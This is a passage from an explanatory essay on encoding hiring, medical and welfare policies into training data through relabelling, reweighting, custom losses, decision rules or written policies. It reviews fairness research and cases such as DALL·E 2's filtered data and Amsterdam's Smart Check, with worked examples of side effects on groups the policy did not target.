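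*Fair Regression* (2019), which applies the approach to numerical predictions, contains the arithmetic that turns group prices into costs for each person. Suppose the current prices come to a surcharge of 0.24 for A and a discount of 0.36 for B, and a wrong answer otherwise costs 1. The weight is the difference between the costs of the two answers:

| | Cost of "yes" | Cost of "no" | Weight | Label used in training |
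|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 0.24 | 1 | 0.76 | Hired |
| A, rejected | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 | Rejected |
| B, hired | −0.36 | 1 | 1.36 | Hired |
| B, rejected | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | Rejected |

These weights follow the same pattern as Kamiran and Calders's. But if the discount for B rises to 1.2, a "yes" for a rejected member of B has a loss of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is lower than the loss for a "no". The method then trains on this person as if the company had hired her. A large enough discount therefore changes labels in the table, not only weights.

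The approach works with any type of classifier. It requires data on each person's group during training, and it balances accuracy against only one definition of fairness at a time.

Jiang and Nachum wanted weights that never change a label, partly for legal reasons. They assume that the people who made the past decisions stayed as close to the correct labels as they could while still being biased. Under that assumption, a case with label y should get the weight

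weight(y) = exp(λc(y)) / [exp(λc(0)) + exp(λc(1))]

The number c encodes the fairness rule. For equal hiring rates, c is 0 for everyone who was rejected. For those who were hired, c is (1 / B's share of applicants) − 1 for members of B and −1 for everyone else. In the example, c is 1.5 for hired members of B and −1 for hired members of A. With λ = 0.2, the weights for members of B are 0.57 if hired and 0.43 if rejected, and the weights for members of A are 0.45 if hired and 0.55 if rejected.

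To find λ, the algorithm trains a model, measures the gap, adjusts λ, recomputes the weights and trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that if their assumption holds, training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the correct labels for a slightly different mix of people. You can't tell from the biased table alone whether the assumption holds.

The result is an ordinary dataset with a column of weights, but the weights are tuned until one particular model meets the rule. Another model trained on the same data might not meet it. Finding the weights also takes several rounds of training, so this kind of data edit takes more computation than Kamiran and Calders's single calculation.

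### What weights and labels express badly

A fixed number of places is hard to write into a table because each label describes one applicant, and no label can mean "yes, unless 200 other people are better". About 22 per cent of the applicants in Jane's table got the job, so a model trained on it may accept a similar share of any similar group. If 3,000 people apply, that is about 660 interviews. A decision rule can sort the scores and take the top 200.

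Absolute rules are also a poor fit for training data. Suppose a job legally requires a licence. Jane could label every unlicensed applicant as rejected, but many models would only learn that lacking a licence counts heavily against someone, and a very strong application might still be accepted. A line of code that removes unlicensed applicants before the model scores them applies the rule without exception.

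Weights are also limited when there are more than two possible answers. A doctor may not mind much if a model confuses two diseases that have the same treatment, but may mind a great deal if it misses one that needs surgery. Autor and colleagues point out that an ordinary class weight depends only on the true disease, not on which wrong answer the model gives. Their alternative is a custom loss with a separate penalty for each combination of true and predicted disease. Resampling can do something similar by including a case several times, but a custom objective is neater here because it doesn't enlarge the table with repeated information.

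### Why weighting can make a model worse

Weights and cut-offs are equivalent only if the model learns the same things either way. Autor and colleagues tested this with a deep neural network on chest X-rays and with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on small everyday photographs. In each test they made one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times as important as any other. They trained one model with those weights and another with the standard loss, then adjusted the second model's predictions with the same kind of formula that turns 0.3 into 0.63.

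They judged both models by the weighted loss, which is the measure that only the first model had trained to minimise. The second did better every time. The figures are averages over five runs, and lower is better:

| Class given extra weight | Trained with weights | Trained without, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% |
| Pneumothorax (X-ray) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% |
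| Cardiomegaly (X-ray) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% |
| Cat (10 kinds of photograph) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (100 kinds of photograph) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Autor and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how a loss function specifies which answer the model should give from how it rewards the model for learning to tell cases apart. Weights of 99 to 1 specify the answer correctly but weaken the reward for learning.

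Suppose one patient has a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia and another has a 50 per cent chance. With weights of 99 to 1, the formula gives 0.92 and 0.99 as the best scores to report for them. These are so close that the network gains little by telling the two patients apart. With the standard loss, the best scores are 0.1 and 0.5, so confusing the patients increases the loss much more. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because engineers would then have to make each training step smaller to compensate.

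Putting the preference in the data through resampling creates the same problem. If pneumonia cases appear 99 times as often in the training set, the network's rewards are the same as if each pneumonia case had a weight of 99. The experiments used weights, but Autor and colleagues treat weighted resampling as another way to do the same thing.

The adjustment afterwards is essential, because plain training without it did significantly worse than weighted training. The effect on final decisions was smaller than the effect on the loss. The importance-weighted measure of correct decisions improved by 5.8 per cent for pneumonia but didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

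Jane has less reason to worry than a hospital does. A ratio of 99 to 1 is extreme, while the largest and smallest weights for the 100 applicants were 1.6 and 0.8, a ratio of 2 to 1. She also has only two classes, and Autor and colleagues say that earlier studies of two-class problems found weaker effects. They also say weighting might help where the first stages of learning are very easy. Still, when a policy only specifies which mistakes are worse, their results support putting it in the decision rule.

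### When to keep preferences out of training

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks whether this advice holds when nobody yet knows how people will use the predictions. The paper is theoretical, deals with yes-or-no outcomes, and assumes that learning is constrained by limited data, computing power and model size. If building in a preference lowers the reward for sharper predictions, and if the candidate models can be ranked from less to more informative, then plain training is at least as good for every later decision. For example, a hospital and an insurer can apply different cut-offs to the same probabilities, and both benefit from sharper ones.

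Suppose 1,000 patients fall into two equal groups, with a 5 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of illness, and missing an ill patient is again four times as bad as a false alarm. With a cut-off of 0.2, the hospital treats the second group. It treats 375 healthy people and misses 25 ill ones, so the weighted error total is 375 + 4 × 25, or 475. Suppose instead that weighted training blurs the groups, so that the underlying probabilities are estimated at 12 and 18 per cent. Nobody reaches the cut-off, the hospital misses all 150 ill patients, and the total rises to 600. Changing the cut-off later cannot fully recover the lost distinction.

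Gans's own calculations limit how widely the theorem applies. The condition about weaker rewards holds for a weighted loss if neither weight is above 1, but it can fail otherwise. For example, it holds for weights of 1 and 0.25 but not for 4 and 1, although the ratio is the same. The overall scale matters because the limits on learning don't grow with the weights. Many training methods penalise complicated models, for instance, and this penalty counts for less when the rest of the loss is larger. An organisation therefore has to compare the two versions, because it can't assume from the theorem that weighting will blur its model.

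Building the preference in can win when people find probabilities hard to use. Gans cites research on radiologists who overrode confident AI scores with less accurate judgements of their own, even though the researchers had told them that the scores were well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities matched how often the disease occurred. In the theory, using a more informative score takes more attention. Building the preference in is better when

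price of attention > value of the lost information / attention saved

A busy doctor might also use the cruder tool but ignore the detailed one, in which case the cruder tool would be more useful.

This exception depends on the user being unable to change the tool. If the hospital trains an ordinary model and has the software display "refer" or "don't refer", the doctor gets a simple message and the hospital keeps the detailed probabilities. This option, which Gans recognises, removes much of the reason for building the preference into training.

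### When the policy changes the target

So far, the company has known what it wants to predict and has only had to decide which mistakes matter more. Jane's policy instead changes who counts as a good applicant. A model trained on the old table might give a novice 0.8 and a veteran 0.3, their chances of being hired under the old practice. Any single cut-off that accepts the veteran also accepts the novice. Lowering the cut-off produces more interviews but doesn't make the company prefer experience.

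With a more elaborate decision rule, the company could add points for each year of experience or use a lower cut-off for veterans, since experience is already a column in the table. For a policy as simple as "at least five years", a filter would take less work and be more exact than any change to the data.

Writing the goal into the dataset becomes more useful when no existing column captures what the company wants. "Experience relevant to this job" may depend on the details of a CV, and recruiters can recognise it more easily than they can define it. If they label a few thousand past applications by the new standard, a model can learn from their judgements. The health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also needed a new label rather than a new cut-off.

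The findings of Autor and colleagues and of Gans concern how to weight errors in predicting an outcome that everyone has already agreed on, so they don't count against this use of data. New labels change which outcome the model predicts. The company can still train on them with the standard loss and use the cut-off to account for some mistakes being worse than others.

### Weights can fade in large networks

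An organisation that prefers weights may find that they have no lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights made a large difference early on, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78 per cent of models that differed only in their random starting points. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

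Weights influence which mistakes a model avoids when it can't avoid them all. A large network can often get every training case right, which leaves no mistakes to trade off. Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained this behaviour mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

Byrd and Lipton could restore some of the effect with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large numbers inside the model. But the strength of the policy then depends on an unrelated technical setting. A manager who asked for a ratio of 4 to 1 would get a different one, and would have to test the model to find out what it was.

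Stopping training early is another option. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With the standard loss, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but didn't separate the rare ones from each other until step 183. With a re-weighted loss, it was learning all the distinctions together by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both losses lead to the same final result, so re-weighting changes only the order of learning.

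*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews research showing that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones, and that altered loss functions, which are again custom objectives, can overcome this problem. The paper itself studies the use of weights when retraining only a network's last layer, a much smaller task in which the model can't fit every case perfectly.

Weights may still be useful in today's largest models. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey published in October, calls reweighting one of the most prominent tools for training language models. *DataFlex* (2026) treats choosing which texts to include as giving each text a weight of 0 or 1, and choosing a mixture of sources as giving each source a weight. Excluding a text has an effect however long training lasts. Language models also tend to see most of their text only a few times, so they may never reach the stage at which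 Byrd and Lipton's weights stopped mattering.

This is less of a problem for Jane. A logistic regression with a few columns can't fit all 4,000 applicants, so her weights should keep their effect. If she used a large network, changing labels would be safer than using weights, because a network that fits every case has to fit the changed labels too. It might still memorise the applicants whose labels were changed without learning why they qualified.

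### A later decision can undo the policy

A model often produces only a shortlist, and a manager then chooses from it. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, studied how the manager's choice affects the results of a policy of shortlisting equal numbers of men and women. They had records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies.

In their theory, the policy's effect depends on how closely the algorithm's scores resemble the manager's judgements. When fewer women than men apply, an equal shortlist requires a lower cut-off for women, so the shortlisted women have lower average scores than the men. If the manager judges people exactly as the algorithm does, she will rate those women lower too, and the policy won't change who gets hired. If her judgements are unrelated to the algorithm's, half the hires will be women. Neither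 outcome requires her to be biased.

To estimate what would happen in practice, Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained one model to predict who passed the first screening and another to predict whom managers advanced after the first interview. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In jobs with fewer female than male applicants, women made up 31 per cent of applicants. The researchers estimated that with equal shortlisting, women would make up 50 per cent of the shortlist but only 41 per cent of hires. In engineering, the figures were 23, 50 and 36 per cent.

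These simulated results show a weakened policy more than a failed one. Engineering ended with the lowest share of women but had the largest gain, 13 percentage points. The differences between job types also give little evidence of the mechanism. Women's share rose from 35 to 45 per cent in finance, where the two scores were most alike, and from 35 to 44 per cent in legal and public relations jobs, where the scores were much less alike. A comparison of 254 individual jobs gives better evidence. Closer agreement between the scores generally went with a smaller estimated share of women after the manager's decision, though that estimate assumes managers wouldn't change their behaviour in response to the policy.

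Parasurama and Ipeirotis also tested a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women whom the manager was likely to rate about equally. This shortlist produced the most diverse hires in their simulations, with little loss of quality. However, they had to invent the quality scores because the records didn't include job performance.

The shortlisting policy in this study is a decision rule, but a data edit that produced the same shortlist would have the same problem. Past managers' decisions are also a common source of labels, and training on them makes a model match those decisions as closely as possible. If Jane's program sends more veterans to a manager who still prefers novices, the manager can turn them down, so the company has to look at who gets hired as well as whom the program selects.

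### Policies that a model reads at use

Another option is to write the policy in words and give it to a language model with each case. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that each take a policy and a piece of content and return a decision with the reasoning behind it. A games forum, for example, could ban posts about cheating and later rewrite the ban without retraining the model.

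In the dataset approach, people label thousands of examples according to a policy, and a traditional moderation classifier learns the rule from those examples without being given the policy itself. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that they are faster and cheaper to run. It says that in some of its recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of all computing. To save time, OpenAI sometimes uses small trained classifiers to pick out content that needs attention, and then has a reasoning model apply the policy to it.

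A model that reads the policy at inference time still needs labelled data. OpenAI trained its internal version of such a model by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements about policies. The model learns from those labels how to apply a policy, so the organisation can change the policy later.

Newer systems are designed to reduce the cost. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that accepts a custom policy and has two modes, a fast one for filtering and a slower one that gives reasons for people to review. But even a small model can need a lot of computation per item. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied the policy of the social network Bluesky with a model called Shieldstral, which had to be queried ten times for each post, once for every category of harm, with the full policy attached each time. *Large Language Models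 in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) lists cost, delay and the need to follow a policy strictly as reasons companies have trained models specially for moderation. Some of these, such as Meta's Llama Guard, also accept a new policy in the prompt.

An organisation can train a model on its policies and also include the policy text in the model's input. The Xiaohongshu models that Wu and colleagues tested did best with both. Training can teach a model how to interpret the parts of a policy that rarely change, while the text supplies the current rules.

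Gans compares training a chatbot on human preferences with having it generate several answers and using a separate scorer to choose one. If the goal is stable and the training signal measures it correctly, training makes good answers more common. If users want different things, or the goal changes, heavy training towards one goal can remove answers that would have suited another. A tutoring company with a settled teaching style could reasonably train that style into the model, while a company serving many clients with different rules has more reason to keep those rules outside it.

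For most tables of past decisions, the evidence favours dividing the policy up. Labels should define what the organisation wants to predict, standard training should learn it, and the decision rule should hold the costs of mistakes, the number of places and any absolute rules. The methods compare as follows:

| Where the policy is | Cost | Ease of change | Inspection | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
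| Changed labels or values | Staff time to decide the new answers, then ordinary training | Edit the data again and retrain every model | Staff can read the rows, but need the written rule and a log to see the policy | Works with almost any learning method, for one policy |
| Case weights | Low for a simple formula, higher if finding the weights takes repeated training | Change the weights and retrain | Easy to see if the weights stay with the table | Needs a method that accepts weights, and the effect may fade in a large network |
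| Custom objective | A specialist has to write and test it | Change the formula and retrain | Short, but few staff can read it | Can be used on new data, but only in software that accepts it |
| Decision rule | Very low for a cut-off or filter | Immediate, with no retraining | Often one number or one line of code | One model can serve many policies that share a target |
| Written policy read at use | High computing cost for each case | Rewrite the text and test the results | Anyone can read the policy, but staff must check how the model applies it | One model can apply many policies |

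## Effects on people the policy did not mention

A company that changes its training data with one group in mind usually changes the results for others too. Those others can lose in four ways. The number of places may be fixed, so a place given to one person is unavailable to another. The trait that the policy rewards may be correlated with a different trait. The outcome may really be more common in one group than in another, which is called a difference in base rates. And the people the model judges later may differ from the people in the training data.

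### A fixed number of places

In the example of 100 applicants, relabelling promoted six people in group B and demoted the six lowest-scoring hires in group A. Suppose 20 of the 60 people in group A had taken a career break, and the company had hired eight of them. The ranker learned from those decisions, so it will probably give people with career breaks low scores, including the eight who were hired. Suppose five of the six demotions fall on those eight. The last column shows what Kamiran and Calders's weights would do instead.

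| Members of group A | People | Hiring rate before | After relabelling | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 20 | 40% | 15% | 30.8% |
| No career break | 40 | 55% | 52.5% | 44.9% |

If the demotions had been spread evenly across all 30 hires, one or two would have gone to people with career breaks. The promotions are unlikely to make up for the loss, because they go to the rejected members of B with the highest scores, and career breaks lower scores in B too. A report comparing A with B would show equal rates and would not reveal the loss.

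Reweighting cuts the odds of everyone in group A by a third, so the gap between people with and without career breaks stays at about 14 or 15 points. Relabelling widens the gap to 37.5 points.

The company could avoid all the demotions by hiring more people. With 50 jobs instead of 40, it could raise group B's rate to 50 per cent and leave group A's results unchanged. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar way to help one group without hurting another, testing eight methods, including reweighting, on 44 prediction tasks. Depending on the method, the number of favourable predictions clearly rose for disadvantaged groups in 37.5 to 84.4 per cent of tasks and clearly fell for privileged groups in 31.3 to 62.5 per cent. These were ordinary classifiers with no quota to fill, so the methods themselves caused the losses.

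The researchers then applied the best method to the disadvantaged groups only. Those groups kept their gains, the privileged groups lost nothing, and the overall share of favourable predictions was only 0.01 higher than when the method was applied to everyone. A lender might accept one extra loan per hundred applicants, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs can't make extra hires. The approach also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. The researchers call this part of the work preliminary.

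### Traits that travel together

Jane's company wants experienced people, who tend to be older. In the version of the example where group B is the 40 applicants with long work experience, the company wants to raise their hiring rate from a quarter to a half, while the rate for the other 60 falls from a half to a third. Suppose 28 of the experienced applicants and 12 of the others are over 40 years old, and that age doesn't affect hiring within either group.

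| Age | People | Hired before | Hired under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 40 | 13 (32.5%) | 18 (45%) |
| 40 or under | 60 | 27 (45%) | 22 (36.7%) |

Nobody edited the age column, and deleting it would not change the result, because the calculation never used it. Some of the shift against younger applicants follows from what the company asked for, since gaining experience takes time. But a manager who approved "more experience" may not have realised that younger applicants would go from being the favoured age group to the disfavoured one.

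The policy can also hurt people who were already worse off than those it was meant to help. Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020), in *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups*, call this the debiasing paradox. In their model, people have two related traits, and the organisation tracks only one. They illustrate the model with coloured shapes, but the numbers are easier to follow with two traits they mention elsewhere, being a woman and looking after children.

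Suppose half of the applicants are women, half are carers, and 80 per cent of the carers are women. Employers mark carers down by 1.5 standard deviations and mark women up by 0.5. The average scores are then:

women: 0.5 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.7

men: −0.2 × 1.5 = −0.3

Women look like the disadvantaged sex, although these employers favour a woman over a man in the same situation. A quota for women closes the gap between the sexes, but it gives more places to women without children to look after, who were already the most favoured applicants. The men who lose places include male carers, who already had the lowest scores.

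Smirnov and colleagues also simulated quotas on real data. Among 5,779 employees of the City of Chicago, a quota giving women a proportional share of the best-paid positions would leave part-time men, who were already under-represented there, with even fewer. In a database of 80,210 scientists ranked by citations, a quota for women would push down men outside the United States, another under-represented group, and leave American women over-represented. Both quotas work for women as a whole, but they harm men who share a disadvantage that the quotas ignore, like the people with career breaks in group A.

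The paradox can also make the selection less accurate. If employers penalise carers but are neutral about sex, a quota by sex corrects for the wrong trait, and if the penalty is large enough, the people selected are less able on average than before the quota. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same example to argue that organisations should consider attributes such as sex and caring together.

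### Filtering pictures and losing women

Removing data can harm a group the policy did not target in the same way. In 2022, OpenAI wanted to keep its image generator DALL·E 2 from producing violent and sexual pictures, so it filtered such pictures out of the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6 per cent.

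To see the effect on a model, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the filters themselves may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, about the next version, gives the same two reasons. The company had also set the filters to remove too much rather than too little. They removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those pictures didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

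OpenAI repaired the balance with weights. Its own illustration starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. A filter that removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs leaves twice as many cats as dogs, and giving each remaining dog a weight of 2 restores the balance. Real pictures don't come sorted into categories, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and used

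weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80 per cent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, because filtering has made pictures like it four times rarer. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that the filter had made rarer.

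With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in captions were both within 1 per cent of their original values. Caption counts are only a rough guide to what the model draws, but OpenAI also found that a model retrained with the weights behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts. The weights restore the original balance, so the original preference for male chief executives remains. They also can't bring back deleted pictures and only make the surviving ones count for more. The repair worked as well as it did because OpenAI had kept the unfiltered data to compare against.

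### How often one fix harms another group

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) measured how often improving fairness on one protected attribute, such as sex, worsens it on another, such as race. They used five datasets that each record two protected attributes, and applied 11 methods to improve fairness on one attribute while ignoring the other. They tested each method in 120 scenarios, using four kinds of model and three measures of fairness, and ran each scenario 20 times. On average, the methods made fairness worse on the ignored attribute in 57.5 per cent of scenarios. The worst method did so in 88.3 per cent.

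The average is less alarming than it sounds, because a method with no real effect on fairness for the ignored attribute would still worsen it slightly about half the time by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted the scenarios with a statistically significant and "large" worsening, which came to 29.1 per cent on average and 69.2 per cent for the worst method. They called a worsening "large" if a randomly chosen run with the method was less fair than one without it at least 71 per cent of the time, so a small but consistent change could qualify.

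The differences between methods are more useful to an organisation than the average. Reweighting made the ignored attribute worse in 49.2 per cent of scenarios, about what chance would give, and had a large effect in only 2.5 per cent. Fair-SMOTE, the method with the 88.3 per cent figure, adds artificial records to balance the data on one attribute, which can unbalance them on another. A third method, reject option classification, changes uncertain predictions after training. When it corrects for sex, it rejects borderline men and accepts borderline women. This widens the gap between the races, because many of the borderline men are non-white and many of the borderline women are white. Non-white men and white women fall near the borderline because each group has one advantage and one disadvantage.

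Chen and colleagues expected fewer side effects where the privileged groups overlap, for instance where men in the data are more often white. Across ten tasks, they found a correlation of −0.64 between overlap and the share of scenarios with side effects, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. Two datasets on health care use had almost the same slight overlap, but fairness for the ignored attribute got worse in 64 to 74 per cent of scenarios in one and about 50 per cent in the other.

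Naming both attributes from the start works much better. When the weights took account of every combination of the two attributes, the largest gap between any two subgroups shrank in 90 per cent of scenarios, and accuracy fell by 0.2 per cent, the same as with one attribute. This approach only helps with attributes that somebody has thought of and recorded, and Jane's table, for example, has no column for career breaks.

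Later studies found that the size of the side effect depends on the method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found side effects of at most 5 per cent for several newer methods and much larger ones for Fair-SMOTE. In *Talking Trees* (2025), researchers asked a model to build a decision tree for school performance that was fair to both genders, and deliberately didn't mention that the data also recorded parents' education. The tree reduced the gender bias, but the researchers warn that such improvements don't automatically extend to attributes the instructions leave out.

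Language models can show a similar pattern. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 on 7,694 examples meant to remove gender bias. In one question, parents choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model has to say which teacher is good. If the text gives no other information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The researchers then tested the models on questions about nine kinds of bias.

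Overall scores rose for every kind of bias in all three models. But on questions where the text did not give enough information to answer, all three got significantly worse at avoiding assumptions about physical appearance. One model also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. Overall scores still rose in these categories because the models improved so much on questions where the text did contain the answer.

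The experiment doesn't establish that the gender content caused the harm. Half of the training questions rewarded the model for picking a person, which might have made it more likely to pick one on any question. A comparison model trained on questions in the same format about a harmless topic would have helped separate the two explanations. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about bias from what the models learned about the format.

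### Groups with different base rates

If a disease really is more common in one group, a policy of equal predictions must lead to more missed cases in that group or more false alarms in the other. Simulations by Ionescu and colleagues show who is worse off when the policy is applied as weights.

Each simulated dataset had 10,000 people, of whom 7,000 were for training and 3,000 for testing. Besides group membership, it had three columns that influenced the illness and were unrelated to the group. The researchers varied the sizes of the groups and made the illness less common, equally common or more common in one of them. With equal rates, the weights did almost nothing. With unequal rates, the harm to the group with more illness depended on its size:

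| Group with more illness | Rise in the share of its cases missed | More missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% of the population | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 |
| 80% of the population | 2.0 points | 20 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because the changes in the two groups' errors nearly cancel out. In a population of 10,000 with a 20 per cent minority, the 2,000 minority members have about 16 more missed cases, and the 8,000 others have about 17 fewer. The minority also has fewer false alarms and the others have more, in similar numbers.

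The researchers repeated the test with six kinds of model, and the rise for a minority with more illness ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 points. With a decision tree, the weights made the groups less equal. Before reweighting, the tree missed nearly the same share of cases in both groups, but afterwards the share it missed was 4.3 points higher in the minority than in the other group.

These results depend on the records being accurate. If a minority's cases go unrecorded, reweighting may help the group instead. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which doctors screen mothers from ethnic minorities less often. The models in the simulations were also given each person's group, and the other columns contained no information about it. In hospitals, developers often leave race out while other columns still contain information about it, and the researchers say the effects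 may differ there.

### New applicants unlike the old ones

Weights correct the gap in one table. For the 100 applicants, they double the odds of everyone in B and cut the odds of everyone in A by a third. Suppose next year's applicants in B are better qualified, so the old model would have given a typical member of either group a 40 per cent chance. The company no longer needs a correction, but the reweighted model still applies it. It gives the typical member of B a 57 per cent chance and the typical member of A a 31 per cent chance, so the bias now runs against A instead of B.

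A model's scores will also be wrong if the outcome is more or less common in the population than in the training data. If half the cases in the training table were positive, the scores will be too high for a population in which few are, and a cut-off that looked sensible in testing will flag too many people.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam met several of these problems in one project. In 2019 it began developing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine, a choice caseworkers had been making. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit them at home. More than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would make investigations fewer and better targeted.

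Amsterdam also released versions of the model and test results after a public records request. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses them, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project with interviews.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It didn't use sex, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and decided in advance that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of people in every group.

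The first version failed that test. The city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

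The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among everyone else. This worked on the measure the city had chosen, as the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, published in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

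The city had not checked how the model treated parents. Lighthouse Reports found that, among people who had done nothing wrong, even the first model flagged full-time parents more often than others. That difference grew after the reweighting by nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had written to officials about this kind of risk. He pointed out that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against, say, women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

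In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy, and went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions had shown a bias against the same two groups.

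The mix of cases in the training data probably explains part of the failure. More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary practice. If 7 per cent of ordinary applications deserve investigation, against 50 per cent in the training data, and nothing else differs, an application that scores 0.56, the model's cut-off, has about a 9 per cent chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was probably too low, and that raising it could have fixed the excess of flags.

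A low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has established what does. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from the earlier ones, so that the weights corrected too much, as in the example of the better-qualified applicants. The staff who judged whether a flag was wrong may have applied different standards. Chance may also have contributed, since only some of the 1,600 applications led to a wrong flag. One check would be to run the model without the weights on the same applications. If that version also flagged too many Dutch nationals, the weights would not be the main cause.

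The evidence about parents is stronger in this respect because it compares the model before and after reweighting. But the city ran the tests itself, for privacy reasons, and couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

### Which measures of fairness conflict

Amsterdam's definition was one of several that it could have chosen, and the first model looks different under each. These are its results by citizenship:

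| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who had done nothing wrong (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among all those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures, the model was harder on people without Dutch citizenship. On the last, it was harder on Dutch citizens, because its flags on them were more often mistaken. The figures imply that the city's staff had judged 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others in this data to deserve investigation.

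With base rates that far apart, some combinations of equal results are impossible. If p is a group's base rate, the definitions of the measures lead to

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR)

where FDR is the false discovery rate and FNR is the false negative rate. Suppose that the city had managed to equalise the last two, with an FDR of 35 per cent and an FNR of 50 per cent in both groups. The false positive rate would then have been 24 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for the others. Nothing in the design of the model could change that, because the only remaining difference in the formula is p.

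When base rates differ, two things are therefore out of reach:

- A model that flags some people rightly and some wrongly can't have equal false positive, false negative and false discovery rates all at once. It can match any two of them.
- A model that does better than guessing can't flag equal shares of both groups while also having equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it writes that reducing the gap in false positive rates will always widen the gap on at least one other measure. In Amsterdam, the gap in false discovery rates did widen. The weights made the model less likely to flag non-Western nationals, so those it still flagged were more likely to be flagged correctly. This lowered their false discovery rate, which was already the lower of the two. But a model with better information makes fewer mistakes of every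 kind and can narrow both gaps together. A perfect model would have no gap in either rate, however much the base rates differed.

In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, the gaps in positive predictions and missed cases both closed while a group became worse off.

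## Auditing a policy written into data

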